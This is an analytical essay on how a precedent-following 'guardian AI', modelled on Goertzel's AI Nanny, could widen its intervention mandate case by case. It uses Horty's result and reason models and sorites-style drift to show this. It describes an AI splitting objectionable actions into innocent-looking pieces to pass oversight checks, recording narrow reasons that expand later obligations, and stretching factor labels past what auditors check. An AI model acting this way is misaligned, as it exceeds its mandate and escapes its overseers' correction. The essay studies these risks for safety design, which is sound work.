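# How an AI that follows precedent could widen its own mandate case by case

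## A guardian AI with a narrow mandate, and what it means to follow precedent

A guardian AI is a powerful AI that prevents certain catastrophes and otherwise leaves people alone. Nobody has built one, but writers on the long-term future of AI have proposed versions since at least 2001, usually to keep dangerous technology in check. The guardian's mandate is the set of situations in which it may intervene and the means it may use. Much of the idea's appeal depends on that mandate staying narrow.

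Even a guardian with a narrow mandate must judge which situations fall within that mandate. It could do this by precedent, as English and American courts do, treating an earlier decision as a reason to decide a later, similar case the same way. The designers would supply a first set of approved examples, the founding cases. The guardian would add its own decisions to them and consult the whole collection, its case base, whenever a new situation arose. Can such a guardian's mandate grow even if every decision faithfully follows the last one? Such growth is called drift, a cumulative movement of the mandate's boundary that no single decision was meant to produce.

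### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called the guardian an "AI Nanny". In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he started from the claim that nobody can practicably halt technological progress, and that this progress lets people do ever greater damage with less money and less intelligence. He expected human institutions to fall behind in monitoring for such damage. He thought the ideal remedy would be a vastly superhuman AI with reliably good values, but considered that well beyond current science. A mildly superhuman system that kept order temporarily seemed easier to build. It would give humanity more time before the Singularity, the hypothesized point at which machine intelligence far surpasses human intelligence.

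"Mildly" is relative, since the Nanny might stand as far above people as people stand above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems.

To balance these powers, Goertzel gives the Nanny a list of built-in goals, several of which restrain it. It has strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against any action whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It must hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. When intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it may be misreading its original goals, it must consider the suggestion with an open mind.

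Other items on the same list broaden the Nanny's mandate. It should help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. That last item has no obvious limit, since many technologies could interfere with a system that watches everything. Goertzel's Nanny therefore has a broad mandate from the start, and a guardian that only prevents certain catastrophes is a narrower version of it.

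The time limit is flexible too. The essay suggests that people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if the 200 years ran out with the hard problems unsolved. A year later Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, allowed for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever. Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, had already shared the 2011 essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and a commenter named Richard Kennaway compared the time limit to the British income tax. Sir Robert Peel introduced the tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and it still expires every year and has to be renewed by the government.

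In a longer reply in the same thread, the commenter jimrandomh points to the inhibition against actions that most people would oppose, and asks about "highly-objectionable actions which can be partitioned into innocent-looking pieces". The inhibition tests actions one at a time, so it could miss these. If the Nanny set out to end all research in some branch of biology, most people would object and the inhibition would stop it. But the Nanny might close one laboratory after an accident, hold back a chemical from another, and let a third one's licence lapse. Each of these actions could pass the test, and the research would still end.

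The commenter also warns that a system's values can shift even if it never changes its own code, because the world changes and so do the definitions the system uses to classify it. The commenter sees the duty to listen as a security hole, since a Nanny that accepts good corrections can also be given bad ones. Goertzel partly concedes this in his essay. He calls the exact specification of goals a tough problem without a perfect solution, and he admits that the Nanny might misread even the instruction to consider that it is misreading things. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected more broadly, and if they are right, the stopgap would save little work. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary of their objection, building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully benevolent AI.

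*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes an older scheme called the Sysop Scenario, in which one operating system underlies the whole Solar System. The system lets people do as they like until someone tries, say, to create and abuse another sentient being. Yudkowsky hoped it would be unobtrusive and wrote that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness".

The objection about innocent-looking pieces seems to assume an AI that plans the whole objectionable result and divides it into pieces that will each pass the check. Goertzel's Nanny could do this, because it chooses the actions it calculates will best achieve its goals. That makes it close to a maximizer, an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected value by one fixed measure of outcomes. A well-known argument holds that maximizers will tend to seek power. A guardian that follows precedent need not plan the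 result. If the pieces still accumulate, it is because each decision made the next one look reasonable.

### How a judge uses an earlier case

Courts follow precedent in the common law, large parts of which judges have built up by deciding disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a dispute over a trust. A trustee, who looks after property for someone else, wrongly gives it away. The recipient paid nothing but acted in good faith, unaware of the wrong. Suppose the court orders the recipient to return the property because it was trust property, the transfer was a breach of trust, and the recipient paid nothing. Features of a case that favour one outcome are called factors, and the factors that the court names as sufficient for its decision are the reason of the case (lawyers call this the *ratio decidendi*). The recipient's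 good faith was a factor on the other side, but the court decided that the reason outweighed it.

Now a second dispute reaches another judge. If nothing important has changed, she follows the precedent and orders the property returned. She must do this even if she thinks the first court got it wrong, unless her court has the power to overrule the earlier decision.

But perhaps the second recipient has already pledged the property as security for a loan. The judge may then distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant way. Her ruling must keep the factors of the old one and add to them, and the first case must still come out the same way under it. She cannot use good faith as the difference, because the first recipient also acted in good faith, and the first court found that this was not enough.

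A judge can also extend a precedent, applying its outcome to a case it leaves open because the two cases are alike. If the law lets people consent to a tattoo, it is a short step to letting them consent to a decorative brand. The step from boxing to sadomasochism is longer, although both involve deliberate harm up to a certain level. No analogy binds her, however close, so a precedent spreads only if judges think it worth extending. She may refuse to extend one simply because she finds its rationale unpersuasive. For instance, the common law long held that a husband could not commit rape against his wife. By the twentieth century lawyers increasingly saw this rule as archaic and objectionable, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy no one suggested extending it to unmarried couples who lived together.

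Overruling, finally, strips a precedent of its force, and the law limits this power. England's Court of Appeal cannot overrule the country's highest court, although it may distinguish that court's decisions. The US Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, but the Congressional Research Service reports that for constitutional precedents the Court asks for a special justification, or at least "strong grounds", beyond disagreement with the earlier reasoning.

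*Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court* (Re, 2014) defends another technique, narrowing. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Re says a court narrows a precedent when it does not apply it to a case that the precedent, on its best reading, covers. A court distinguishes a precedent when the best reading does not cover the case. The encyclopedia uses "distinguishing" for both, and this wider sense is more useful for a guardian because it would have to decide for itself what the best reading is.

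A judge need not extend a precedent, but if she does, her decision becomes a precedent too. Judges bound by it must then follow it or distinguish it, and they may not distinguish it on grounds that imply she was wrong. This asymmetry matters for drift. *Precedent as Permission* argues that even a precedent that binds nobody is useful, because it offers a shortcut to a pretty good answer and protects against pressure to depart from past cases. A guardian's case base would offer both benefits.

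Applying a written rule is a different exercise. A statute has an official text, and the judge asks whether the new situation falls under its words. A precedent has no official wording, so a great deal depends on how broadly a later judge describes it. In one famous case someone fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. Was that a decision about beverages, about consumables, about articles for human use, or about anything that can injure people if the maker is careless? Every one of these descriptions fits the facts. The court's own reasoning will tend to favour one of them, but not always clearly. (Statutes need interpretation as well, so the contrast is one of degree.)

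Pursuing a goal is even less like following precedent. Someone pursuing a goal looks ahead to results and treats a past decision as a hint about what works, dropping it when it stops being useful. Most people run their own lives this way. A judge, however, gives an earlier decision weight because a court made it. A guardian that treated its own past decisions as binding would therefore behave like an institution, and its designers would have to build that in deliberately.

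There might be good reasons for a guardian AI to follow precedent. Outsiders who know its past cases can make a reasonable guess at its next decision, and people in similar situations get similar treatment. Some researchers have proposed case law as a way to align AI systems in general. However, courts work alongside opposing lawyers, appeal judges and legislatures that can change the law, and a lone guardian would have none of these unless someone added them. The closest substitute in Goertzel's design is the duty to listen.

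### Five cases

Take a guardian with the following mandate: it may stop computing projects that would create an uncontrollable AI.

Suppose a company is days away from finishing a training run, the long computation on thousands of chips that turns data into a working AI model. The run will produce a system that nobody can control, so the guardian shuts it down. The guardian's designers intended it to do exactly this, and may well have included such a case among the founding cases.

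The guardian also stops the next run, which is smaller. This run will not produce an uncontrollable system, but it uses the same technique on the same machines, and its owner could later train the result further. Nobody can say at what size a run becomes dangerous.

Then the guardian finds a hoard of unused chips in a warehouse. It had stopped the smaller run, which was harmless in itself, because of what that run would make possible. The hoard makes the same thing possible, and its owner could start a run within a week, so the guardian seizes the chips.

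A researcher now prepares to publish a training method that cuts the number of chips needed for a dangerous run by 90%. To a builder short of computing power, the method is as useful as the warehouse. If the guardian may take away the chips, it seems odd to allow a method that replaces them, so the guardian blocks publication.

Finally, a lecturer who knows the method announces a course that teaches it. The guardian blocked the paper because it would have spread the method, and the course would spread it too, though more slowly and to fewer people.

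| Feature | Training run | Smaller run | Hoard of chips | Publication | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would itself produce an uncontrollable AI | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Has a computation under way | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Puts many chips in one place | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Supplies something a builder could use at once | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Makes an uncontrollable AI more likely | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

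Each case differs from the next in one of five features, but the training run and the course share only the last, which is also found in chip factories, mathematics lessons and much of ordinary life. Both the situations in which the guardian intervenes and its means have changed. It starts by cutting the power to a machine that is about to do something terrible and ends by stopping a person from speaking to a room of students, where harm would come only if one of them learned the method, got hold of chips and decided to use them.

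A guardian that applied the mandate as a written rule would probably have stopped at the warehouse, because a stack of idle chips is hardly a computing project. A maximizer would not have needed the warehouse case. Depending on its calculation, it could have banned the course on the day it began or ignored it for good. The guardian that follows precedent reaches the course only through the cases in between.

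The guardian could also have stopped at any of these steps, most likely at the move from the hoard to the publication. A scientific paper is speech, unlike a warehouse of chips, and a careful judge would treat that difference as important. Whether the guardian does so depends on what it takes the issue to be. In the encyclopedia's example, knives are like guns if the issue is weapons, and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. Similarly, the paper is like the chips if the issue is what a builder still lacks, and like a newspaper if the issue is what a guardian may interfere with.

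## What one decision commits the next one to

Whether the guardian could have stopped at the publication depends on what its earlier decisions committed it to. The philosopher John Horty worked out two formal models of that commitment, the result model and the reason model, both simple enough to check by hand.

A case in these models is a list of factors, each favouring one side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) traces the format to CATO, a program that argues about American trade-secret law and has 13 factors for each side. For instance, bribing an employee favours the plaintiff, and a lack of security measures favours the defendant. For a guardian, the two sides are intervening and leaving things alone. The factors have no numerical weights, so the only way to learn that one group of factors outweighs another is to find a case in which someone decided that it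 did.

### The result model

Suppose the guardian intervened in case X. Write X⁺ for the factors in X that favour intervening and X⁻ for the factors against. This precedent forces the guardian to intervene in a new case Y when

X⁺ ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. In words, the new case must have at least the precedent's factors for intervening, and no factor against it that the precedent lacked. If intervening was right in X, it is right all the more in Y. Precedents for leaving alone work the same way with the sides swapped. A case that no precedent forces in either direction is an open case.

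*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about trade secrets. A plaintiff who had taken security measures won against a defendant who obtained her secret by deceiving her, even though she had told outsiders about it and the information was available elsewhere. If a new case differs only in that the plaintiff told nobody, she must win again, because the change removes a point against her. But if the next defendant bribed an employee and anyone could reverse-engineer the product, the court may decide either way, because no earlier decision in the example weighs bribery against reverse engineering.

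Forcing is transitive. If X forces Y, and Y, once decided, forces Z, then X already forced Z. Z has all of Y's factors for intervening, and Y has all of X's, so Z has all of X's. Similarly, Z has no factor against intervening that Y lacks, and Y has none that X lacks, so Z has none that X lacks. The decision in Y therefore added nothing. A guardian that intervened only in forced cases could decide a million of them and still have the mandate the founding cases set.

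A mandate can grow only through open cases, and the guardian whose interventions went from a training run to a lecture course met four of them in a row. We can treat the five features in the table of its cases as factors for intervening, and assume for now that nothing counts against intervening. Each case after the training run lacks a factor that the one before it had, so no precedent required the guardian to intervene, and each time it did, it made an extension.

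Five factors, each present or absent, give 32 combinations. After the training run, the case base forces intervention in only one of these, the combination with all five. After the smaller run it forces intervention in two, after the hoard four, after the publication eight and after the course 16. Those 16 cover everything that makes an uncontrollable AI more likely, including chip factories. Only a factor against intervening that was absent from the earlier cases could now exempt a chip factory. Later decisions cannot shrink the forced set unless the guardian overrules or reinterprets an earlier decision.

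### The reason model

The result model leaves out the reasons for a decision. Horty drew on the legal philosopher Grant Lamond for the reason model. Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) argues that later courts must treat a precedent as a correct decision on the balance of reasons in the earlier case, and that a precedent does not create a rule as a statute does.

*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins 2026) gives a recent statement of the formal version. A case has three parts: the facts X, the outcome, and a stated reason R, which is some or all of the factors in X that favour the outcome. The decision ranks R above every opposing factor in X and every combination of them. It also ranks any reason that contains R above them, because adding favourable factors cannot weaken a reason. A new decision is permissible if its rankings do not contradict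 any already in the case base, and a case is forced if only one outcome is permissible.

For a precedent in which the guardian intervened, this comes down to a test much like the earlier one:

R ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻

The only change is that R has replaced X⁺. Since R is often smaller than X⁺, more new cases will contain it, so the precedent constrains more of them. Mullins notes that a reason that lists more factors constrains later courts less. Liu and colleagues treat the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which every decision gives all its favourable factors as its reason.

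A dispute over a cocktail shows the difference. A man named Mason sued the Jack Daniel Distillery over his recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade. Among the factors in his favour were that he had kept the recipe secure and that the product was unique. The defendants argued that others could easily duplicate it. Mason won, and Bench-Capon points out that the court did not mention uniqueness when it answered the argument about duplication. On the reason model, he concludes, the decision ranks security measures alone above ease of duplication, so a later plaintiff with a quite ordinary product can rely on it. On the result model she could not, because her case lacks a factor that Mason's had. (Bench-Capon sorted the case into factors himself, for illustration, and warns against relying on his analysis in court.)

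Suppose the guardian's first decision had been to stop the training run, and it had given as its only reason that the run made an uncontrollable AI more likely. With no opposing reason to weigh against that one, the decision would have committed the guardian to all four later interventions, including the one involving the course. Nobody would have objected to stopping the run, since the designers wanted it stopped.

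### A forced decision with a new reason

Once the reasons for past decisions count as precedent, a guardian can widen its mandate even if it intervenes only where it has to. Suppose direct danger, imminence and concealment favour intervening, and lawfulness favours not intervening.

| | Factors for intervening | Factor against | Outcome | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | direct danger, imminence, concealment | lawfulness | intervene | direct danger and imminence |
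| Case 2 | direct danger, imminence, concealment | lawfulness | intervene (forced) | concealment |
| Case 3 | concealment | lawfulness | open after Case 1, forced after Case 2 | |

In Case 1 the guardian intervenes because of direct danger and imminence, and so ranks those two factors together above lawfulness. The decision doesn't settle how concealment alone compares with lawfulness.

Case 2 has the same facts. To leave this project alone, the guardian would have to rank lawfulness above the factors for intervening, which include direct danger and imminence. That would contradict Case 1, so it must intervene. However, the model doesn't require it to repeat the reason it gave in Case 1. It may give any reason found in the facts, as long as the resulting ranking doesn't contradict the case base. If it discovered the project because someone was hiding it, it might record concealment as its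 reason, and the case base would then rank concealment above lawfulness.

Case 3 is a lawful project that its owners conceal and that poses no direct or imminent danger, such as a company hiding its research from competitors. If only Case 1 had been decided, the guardian could have left the company alone, because ranking lawfulness above concealment would not have contradicted any precedent. After Case 2 that ranking would contradict precedent, so the guardian has to intervene.

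Four factors allow 16 combinations. Case 1 forces intervention in four of them, and Case 2 raises the number to ten. Under the result model, Case 1 forces intervention in only two, and Case 2 adds none because the facts have not changed.

A reviewer who checked only outcomes would have approved Case 2, because intervening was correct by the standard of Case 1. The owners in Case 2 would have lost whichever reason the guardian gave. The new reason affects the owners in Case 3, who had no part in Case 2 and may not have existed at the time. When the guardian decides their case, it can truthfully report that precedent left it no choice.

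This can happen only if the new reason leaves out part of the reason that forced the outcome. If the guardian had cited direct danger, imminence and concealment in Case 2, it would have committed itself to nothing new. Requiring the guardian to give its full reasons is therefore an obvious safeguard.

The order of the cases also affects how wide the guardian's mandate becomes. Suppose the company in Case 3 had come up before Case 2, and the guardian had left it alone because it was acting lawfully. That decision would rank lawfulness above concealment. The guardian would still have to intervene in Case 2, but it could no longer give concealment alone as its reason, so the same three sets of facts would leave it with a narrower mandate.

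Real courts may not fit this derivation well. Mullins notes that English courts seldom state the reason for a decision expressly, and that a settled version often emerges only as later courts apply the decision. He leans towards the view that a court's wording constrains later courts informally, while the facts and the outcome bind them formally. An English judge faced with Case 3 might well disregard the wording of Case 2. A guardian that stored a reason with every decision and tested new cases against those reasons would not do the same unless its designers built it to.

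### Getting out of a precedent

In the reason model, as in the dispute over trust property, a decision-maker who distinguishes a precedent must rely on at least one opposing factor that the precedent lacked. Mullins imagines an airline that refused to let a passenger bring his crocodile on board. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, which favoured the passenger, but the court held that the airline had not discriminated because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk. The next passenger has a dog that is also restrained and a risk, but it is her assistance animal, and the court can find for her on that ground.

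That ruling leaves the crocodile case intact and adds to the case base the constraint that being an assistance animal outranks being a risk. A third passenger whose assistance dog is not on a leash must therefore win too. Distinguishing a precedent always adds constraints in this way. For a guardian, these constraints could favour leaving people alone, in which case a long series of distinguished cases would limit the mandate.

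But the guardian does not have to distinguish a case just because it can. Suppose the concealed company in Case 3 also supplies a hospital, which counts as a new factor against intervening. The guardian may now leave the company alone, as long as its reason includes the hospital. It may also intervene, again because of concealment. Concealment would then outrank lawfulness and the hospital combined, so the guardian could not leave the next concealed hospital supplier alone on those grounds.

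Both outcomes are permissible here, as in every open case, so the models never require an extension. They can require an intervention that the founding cases left open, as in Case 3, but only after an earlier decision has settled the matter. They also contain no measure of closeness. A case that lacks one of the precedent's necessary factors is just as open as a case that has nothing in common with it. If the guardian moves from a warehouse of chips to a scientific paper, something outside the models must persuade it that the two are alike, and likeness, unlike forcing, does not pass reliably along a chain of cases.

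A court that thinks an earlier reason applies too broadly can also reinterpret it. In the airline example, a later court that wants to keep unleashed dogs off planes might decide that the assistance dog was allowed because it was an assistance animal and on a leash. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. It closely resembles the narrowing that Re defends, except that here the original reason was clear. The House of Lords did something similar with an old doctrine under which employers were not liable when one employee injured another. It read the earlier cases as covering only employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity.

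Rereading removes rankings from the case base, so Horty regards it as overruling. Mullins prefers the term "constrained overruling", because the court must keep the old outcome and may add only factors that were present in the old case. He also proves that if courts reread every case as narrowly as possible, the reason model turns into the result model.

The guardian could use this to repair Case 2 by rereading the decision as resting on direct danger, imminence and concealment together, which would reopen Case 3. But it has to do so before it decides Case 3. If it follows the careless wording of Case 2 and intervenes, the case base will contain a project whose only factor for intervening was concealment, and the guardian will have no other factor with which to narrow that reason. Even under the result model, it will then have to intervene in every lawful, concealed project unless some new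 factor counts against intervening.

Mullins also explores a rule that a court rereading one case must reread related cases in the same way. The guardian then could not even repair Case 2, because the longer reason does not fit the facts of Case 3. Mullins is inclined to treat the rule as a matter of coherence rather than a strict prohibition, so a court may reread one case alone but will look opportunistic if it does. Either way, the more often courts have applied a reason in different circumstances, the harder it is to take back.

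### Conflicting precedents

The guardian reached Case 3 without contradicting itself. By definition, a permissible decision keeps a consistent case base consistent, so an auditor who searched the guardian's records for contradictions would find none, however much the mandate had widened.

Horty's models assume that the initial case base is consistent. Actual case law often is not, and *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) shows how this can bind a later court to contradictory outcomes. In its example, a plaintiff who took security measures wins a trade-secret case even though the product is reverse-engineerable and she told outsiders the secret. A second plaintiff, who took the same measures, told nobody and was deceived by the defendant, loses despite having a stronger case. In a third dispute, the plaintiff took security measures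 and was deceived, but also told outsiders the secret, and the product is reverse-engineerable. Under the result model, the first case now requires a decision for the plaintiff and the second requires one for the defendant.

When precedents conflict, common-law systems follow the more recent decision of the higher court. Before comparing precedents by rank and date, the formal model in *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) excludes decisions overruled by a court with the power to do so. It also excludes decisions made *per incuriam*, that is, in ignorance of a precedent that should have bound the court.

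A lone guardian has no higher court, so when its precedents conflict, only their dates can determine which one prevails. If the latest always prevails, any later decision that conflicts with a founding case overrides it. For example, the designers might approve leaving a lawful, concealed project alone in a founding case. Years later, the guardian might fail to find this case in its records and shut a similar project down. An English court could disregard the later decision as *per incuriam*, meaning that it was made in ignorance of a binding authority. A guardian that always followed its newest precedent would treat the mistake as law from then on. The designers could prevent this by giving the founding cases the rank of a higher court's decisions.

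### Who decides which factors are present

The main criticism of both models is that they take the factors as given. By the time the formal test begins, someone has already decided that a danger was "direct" or "imminent". Mullins accepts that the models take the facts of a case and the reason for its decision as inputs, and that they go directly from factors to outcome, whereas legal reasoning often goes through intermediate steps.

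In *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022) divide legal reasoning into stages. A court accepts facts on the evidence, ascribes factors based on those facts, uses the factors to resolve the issues, and derives the outcome from the resolved issues. Ascribing factors takes judgment. A company may have locked its doors and made its staff sign agreements, but whether its security measures were adequate depends on how strict a standard the court applies. The same facts supply a factor for the plaintiff if the measures were adequate and for the defendant if they were not. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note that researchers in AI and law have paid less attention to this stage than to the others.

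The result about forced cases is less reassuring if the guardian can stretch the words that describe a case. Suppose a founding case describes a training run as "imminent" when it is three days from completion. The guardian later applies the word to a run that will finish in a week, and then to one that will finish in a month. All three cases have the same factors, so each later one is a forced case, and formally the guardian has not extended its mandate. But it is now intervening ten times as far ahead of completion as the designers approved.

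Bench-Capon and Atkinson answer the criticism by allowing argument over which factors a case contains. An opponent can ask whether a factor is present, or whether the new case contains a further factor that weakens the argument. Precedents then fix the "switching points" at which a factor starts or stops applying. This makes each finding that a factor applies visible and open to challenge. However, someone would have to challenge the guardian's findings, and precedents about switching points can shift gradually like any others.

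Another reply is to replace some factors with scales, which the literature calls dimensions. If the case base records the number of days to completion, a precedent at three days forces intervention only at three days or fewer, other things being equal. The run a month away then becomes an open case again. This works well for time or computing power, but it is harder to see what scale would measure concealment.

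Bench-Capon adds a different kind of structure by grouping factors under the issues they bear on. A court can then borrow the part of a precedent that deals with one issue and ignore differences on the others. In the lemonade case the wrong was a breach of confidence, but a plaintiff whose employee took a bribe can still cite it on whether the recipe was a trade secret. This makes substantially more precedents usable, which helps in explaining a decision but would also give a guardian more to extend. Bench-Capon also had to choose how to group the factors. To make the lemonade precedent fit his scheme, he lists security measures under both the value of the information and its secrecy.

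Whether the guardian has to intervene in Case 3 also depends on which factors the designers listed. They did not list the absence of danger. If they had listed it as a factor for leaving people alone, Case 3 would contain an opposing factor that Case 2 lacked, and the guardian could distinguish Case 2. Mullins discusses this device and finds it unreliable as a general solution. The absence of bribery, for example, doesn't count in a defendant's favour, though the absence of danger does seem an excellent reason for a guardian to leave people alone.

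His other worry, which is more serious here, is whether a court with no information about a factor should conclude that the factor is absent. A guardian will often lack information about a project because its owners are concealing it. If the guardian treats missing evidence of danger as absence of danger, that will count in favour of every well-hidden project. If it doesn't, it will still have to intervene under Case 2 whenever it cannot see inside a lawful, concealed project.

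## How small steps of similarity add up, and in which direction

Horty's models do not measure how close cases are to each other. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), the economists Rizzo and Whitman use a very simple measure, placing every possible case on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the clearest case for not taking some action and 1 is the clearest case for taking it. Two cases count as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart.

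Suppose the action is an intervention by the guardian. The guardian first intervenes in a case at 0.95, where the need is clear enough. The next case, at 0.9, is similar, so the guardian follows precedent and intervenes again. It does the same at 0.85, 0.8 and so on. After 17 steps of 0.05, it is intervening at 0.1, where the case for leaving people alone is nearly as clear as it can be. Each new case was only half the permitted distance from a precedent. Rizzo and Whitman call this process "sorites with precedent", after an ancient puzzle about heaps.

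Each extension relied only on similarity to the previous case, and similarity is not transitive. The cases at 0.95 and 0.9 are similar, as are those at 0.9 and 0.85, but those at 0.95 and 0.85 are exactly 0.1 apart, which is too far to pass the test.

This is easy to see from outside, but Rizzo and Whitman argue that someone deciding the cases may miss it, because cases some distance apart are sometimes alike, and finding out takes effort. To notice the slide, the decision-maker has to look at the cumulative effect of many small decisions, which isn't necessary for deciding any single case. A guardian whose cases had real numbers attached could check this instantly. If it compared new cases only with the founding case at 0.95, it would stop just above 0.85. But real cases don't have numbers attached, so the guardian would have to judge for itself how far a lecture course is from a training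 run.

### The paradox of the heap

The sorites paradox takes its name from the Greek word for a heap and is usually attributed to Eubulides, a philosopher of the 4th century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so two grains don't make a heap, nor do three, and by the same reasoning nor do a million. The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never stops it from being a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

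The puzzle can arise with any word that has blurred boundaries, including words in legal rules. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, adapts an example about bald tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald if it wasn't already. By this reasoning, no tyre is ever bald, and nobody can break a rule against driving on bald tyres.

Most philosophers think the argument goes wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where. Some hold that a heap begins at a precise number of grains, which nobody can know. Others think that in the middle of the series there is no fact about whether the grains form a heap. Diana Raffman holds that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places. Going down from age 60 to 20, a competent speaker might stop calling ballerinas old at 33, 32, or 31 and a half. The choice among these is arbitrary,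 but using the word competently requires stopping somewhere.

Silk doubts that theories of vagueness, which try to solve the paradox, help judges much. Judges still have to decide how to proceed in borderline cases, whether the law there is unsettled or settled in a way nobody can know. A guardian facing a case at 0.6 likewise needs a practice for handling such cases, which a theory of the word "dangerous" won't supply.

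Ordinary speakers have a way out that a guardian following precedent may lack. A speaker made to go through the series one item at a time will switch at some point, and on an earlier hypothesis of Raffman's, the switch also changes how she is inclined to describe the items just behind her. Having stopped at 32, she would now deny that 33 is old, although she said the opposite a moment ago. So she never has to treat two neighbouring ages differently from the same point of view. The guardian cannot revise its last few decisions so easily, because they are in its case base and it treats them as binding. It may decline to extend them, but then it must treat two nearly identical cases differently and stand by both decisions.

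### What makes two cases alike

Someone has to decide what the scale from 0 to 1 measures, and the number doesn't show how much judgment that takes. Rizzo and Whitman argue that identifying similarity requires a theory, stated or unstated, of which features matter. An orange is like a banana, and a banana is like a cigar, but it doesn't follow that an orange is like a cigar, because the first likeness is in use or origin and the second is in shape.

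A chain of that kind goes wrong because the theory changes halfway along. The chain from 0.95 to 0.1 doesn't have this fault, because it uses the same scale and the same test throughout. An auditor would need different checks for the two. Asking the guardian to name how each pair of cases is alike would reveal the change of theory in the chain with the orange and the cigar, but it would miss a slide along a single scale, because the guardian could honestly give the same answer at all 17 steps.

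The five cases that led from a training run to a lecture course seem to combine both faults. Each comparison was reasonable on its own, but the kind of similarity changed from sharing machines at the start to spreading a method at the end.

Rizzo and Whitman expect more slippage where decision-makers hold different theories. One court, using its own theory, finds a second case like the first, and a later court, using another theory, finds a third case like the second. The result may fit neither theory. Even a single guardian could resemble a succession of courts if its developers replaced its underlying model every year or two.

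A sharper definition of the mandate would help only if the guardian could apply it. Rizzo and Whitman use the term "empirical vagueness" for concepts that are precise in theory but hard to apply for lack of information. Their example is economic efficiency in accident law. It has a fairly exact definition, but courts seldom have the facts to calculate it, so they rely on what other courts have called efficient, and the boundary can still shift. A mandate to stop any project that raises the probability of an uncontrollable AI by more than one percentage point would have the same weakness. Nobody can measure that increase, so in practice the guardian would compare each project with those it had already judged to be over the line.

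### An illustrative calculation

In Rizzo and Whitman's example, the cases arrive in perfect descending order. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what happens if they arrive in no particular order.

Suppose each new case is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The guardian starts with one precedent, an intervention at 0.95, and intervenes in any case that is stronger than a past intervention or similar to one. Humans decide all other cases, and their decisions are not added to the case base. The boundary is the lowest point at which the guardian has intervened so far.

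Only a case within 0.1 below the boundary can move it. One case in ten lands there, on average 0.05 below the boundary, so the boundary falls by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per case. Falling 0.85, from 0.95 to 0.1, therefore takes about 170 cases, or less than six months at one case a day. Over that time, the share of cases that humans decide drops from 85% to practically none. The boundary would fall just as fast even if humans chose to leave alone every case they decided.

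A stricter test of similarity slows this down but doesn't stop it. If two cases had to be less than 0.05 apart to count as similar, half as many would be close enough to move the boundary, and each would move it half as far. The fall would then take about 680 cases, four times as many.

Now let the guardian also record refusals, meaning decisions to leave a case alone. It starts with one refusal at 0.05 and leaves alone any case that is weaker than a past refusal or similar to one. This second boundary rises by 0.005 per case while the first one falls. The gap between them starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 0.01 per case, so it is down to 0.1 after about 80 cases, with the lowest intervention near 0.55 and the highest refusal near 0.45. (The true average is slightly higher, since towards the end some cases are similar to precedents on both sides and close less of the gap.)

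If only a quarter of refusals are recorded, the upper boundary still falls by 0.005 per case, but the lower one rises by 0.00125. They come within 0.1 of each other after about 128 cases, and by then the guardian is intervening at 0.31.

| What the guardian records | Lowest intervention | Highest refusal | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions only | 0.10 | none | 170 |
| All interventions, a quarter of refusals | 0.31 | 0.21 | 128 |
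| All interventions and all refusals | 0.55 | 0.45 | 80 |
| A quarter of interventions, all refusals | 0.79 | 0.69 | 128 |
| Refusals only | none | 0.90 | 170 |

The bottom half of the table mirrors the top half. Rizzo and Whitman make the same point about their own example, where the outcome depends on the first precedents. If the early cases are clear ones for doing nothing, the decision-maker slides towards inaction and ends up doing nothing in a case that anyone would otherwise have thought clearly called for action. In the same way, the guardian would let someone finish an uncontrollable AI because it had not intervened in a slightly less alarming case the week before.

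So in this calculation, whether a guardian's mandate expands or contracts depends on which cases reach it and which of its decisions become precedents, not on similarity itself. The calculation also assumes that the guardian extends a precedent whenever it can. If it did so only half the time and kept no record when it declined, it would need about 340 cases instead of 170 to reach 0.1.

### Refusals that leave no record

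When the guardian shuts something down, the owner complains and somebody asks for the reasons. When it leaves a bakery or a chess club alone, nobody would think to write that down. A guardian that watched the whole world would leave things alone billions of times, and its designers would be tempted to store only the cases in which it acted, which would put it in the top row of the table.

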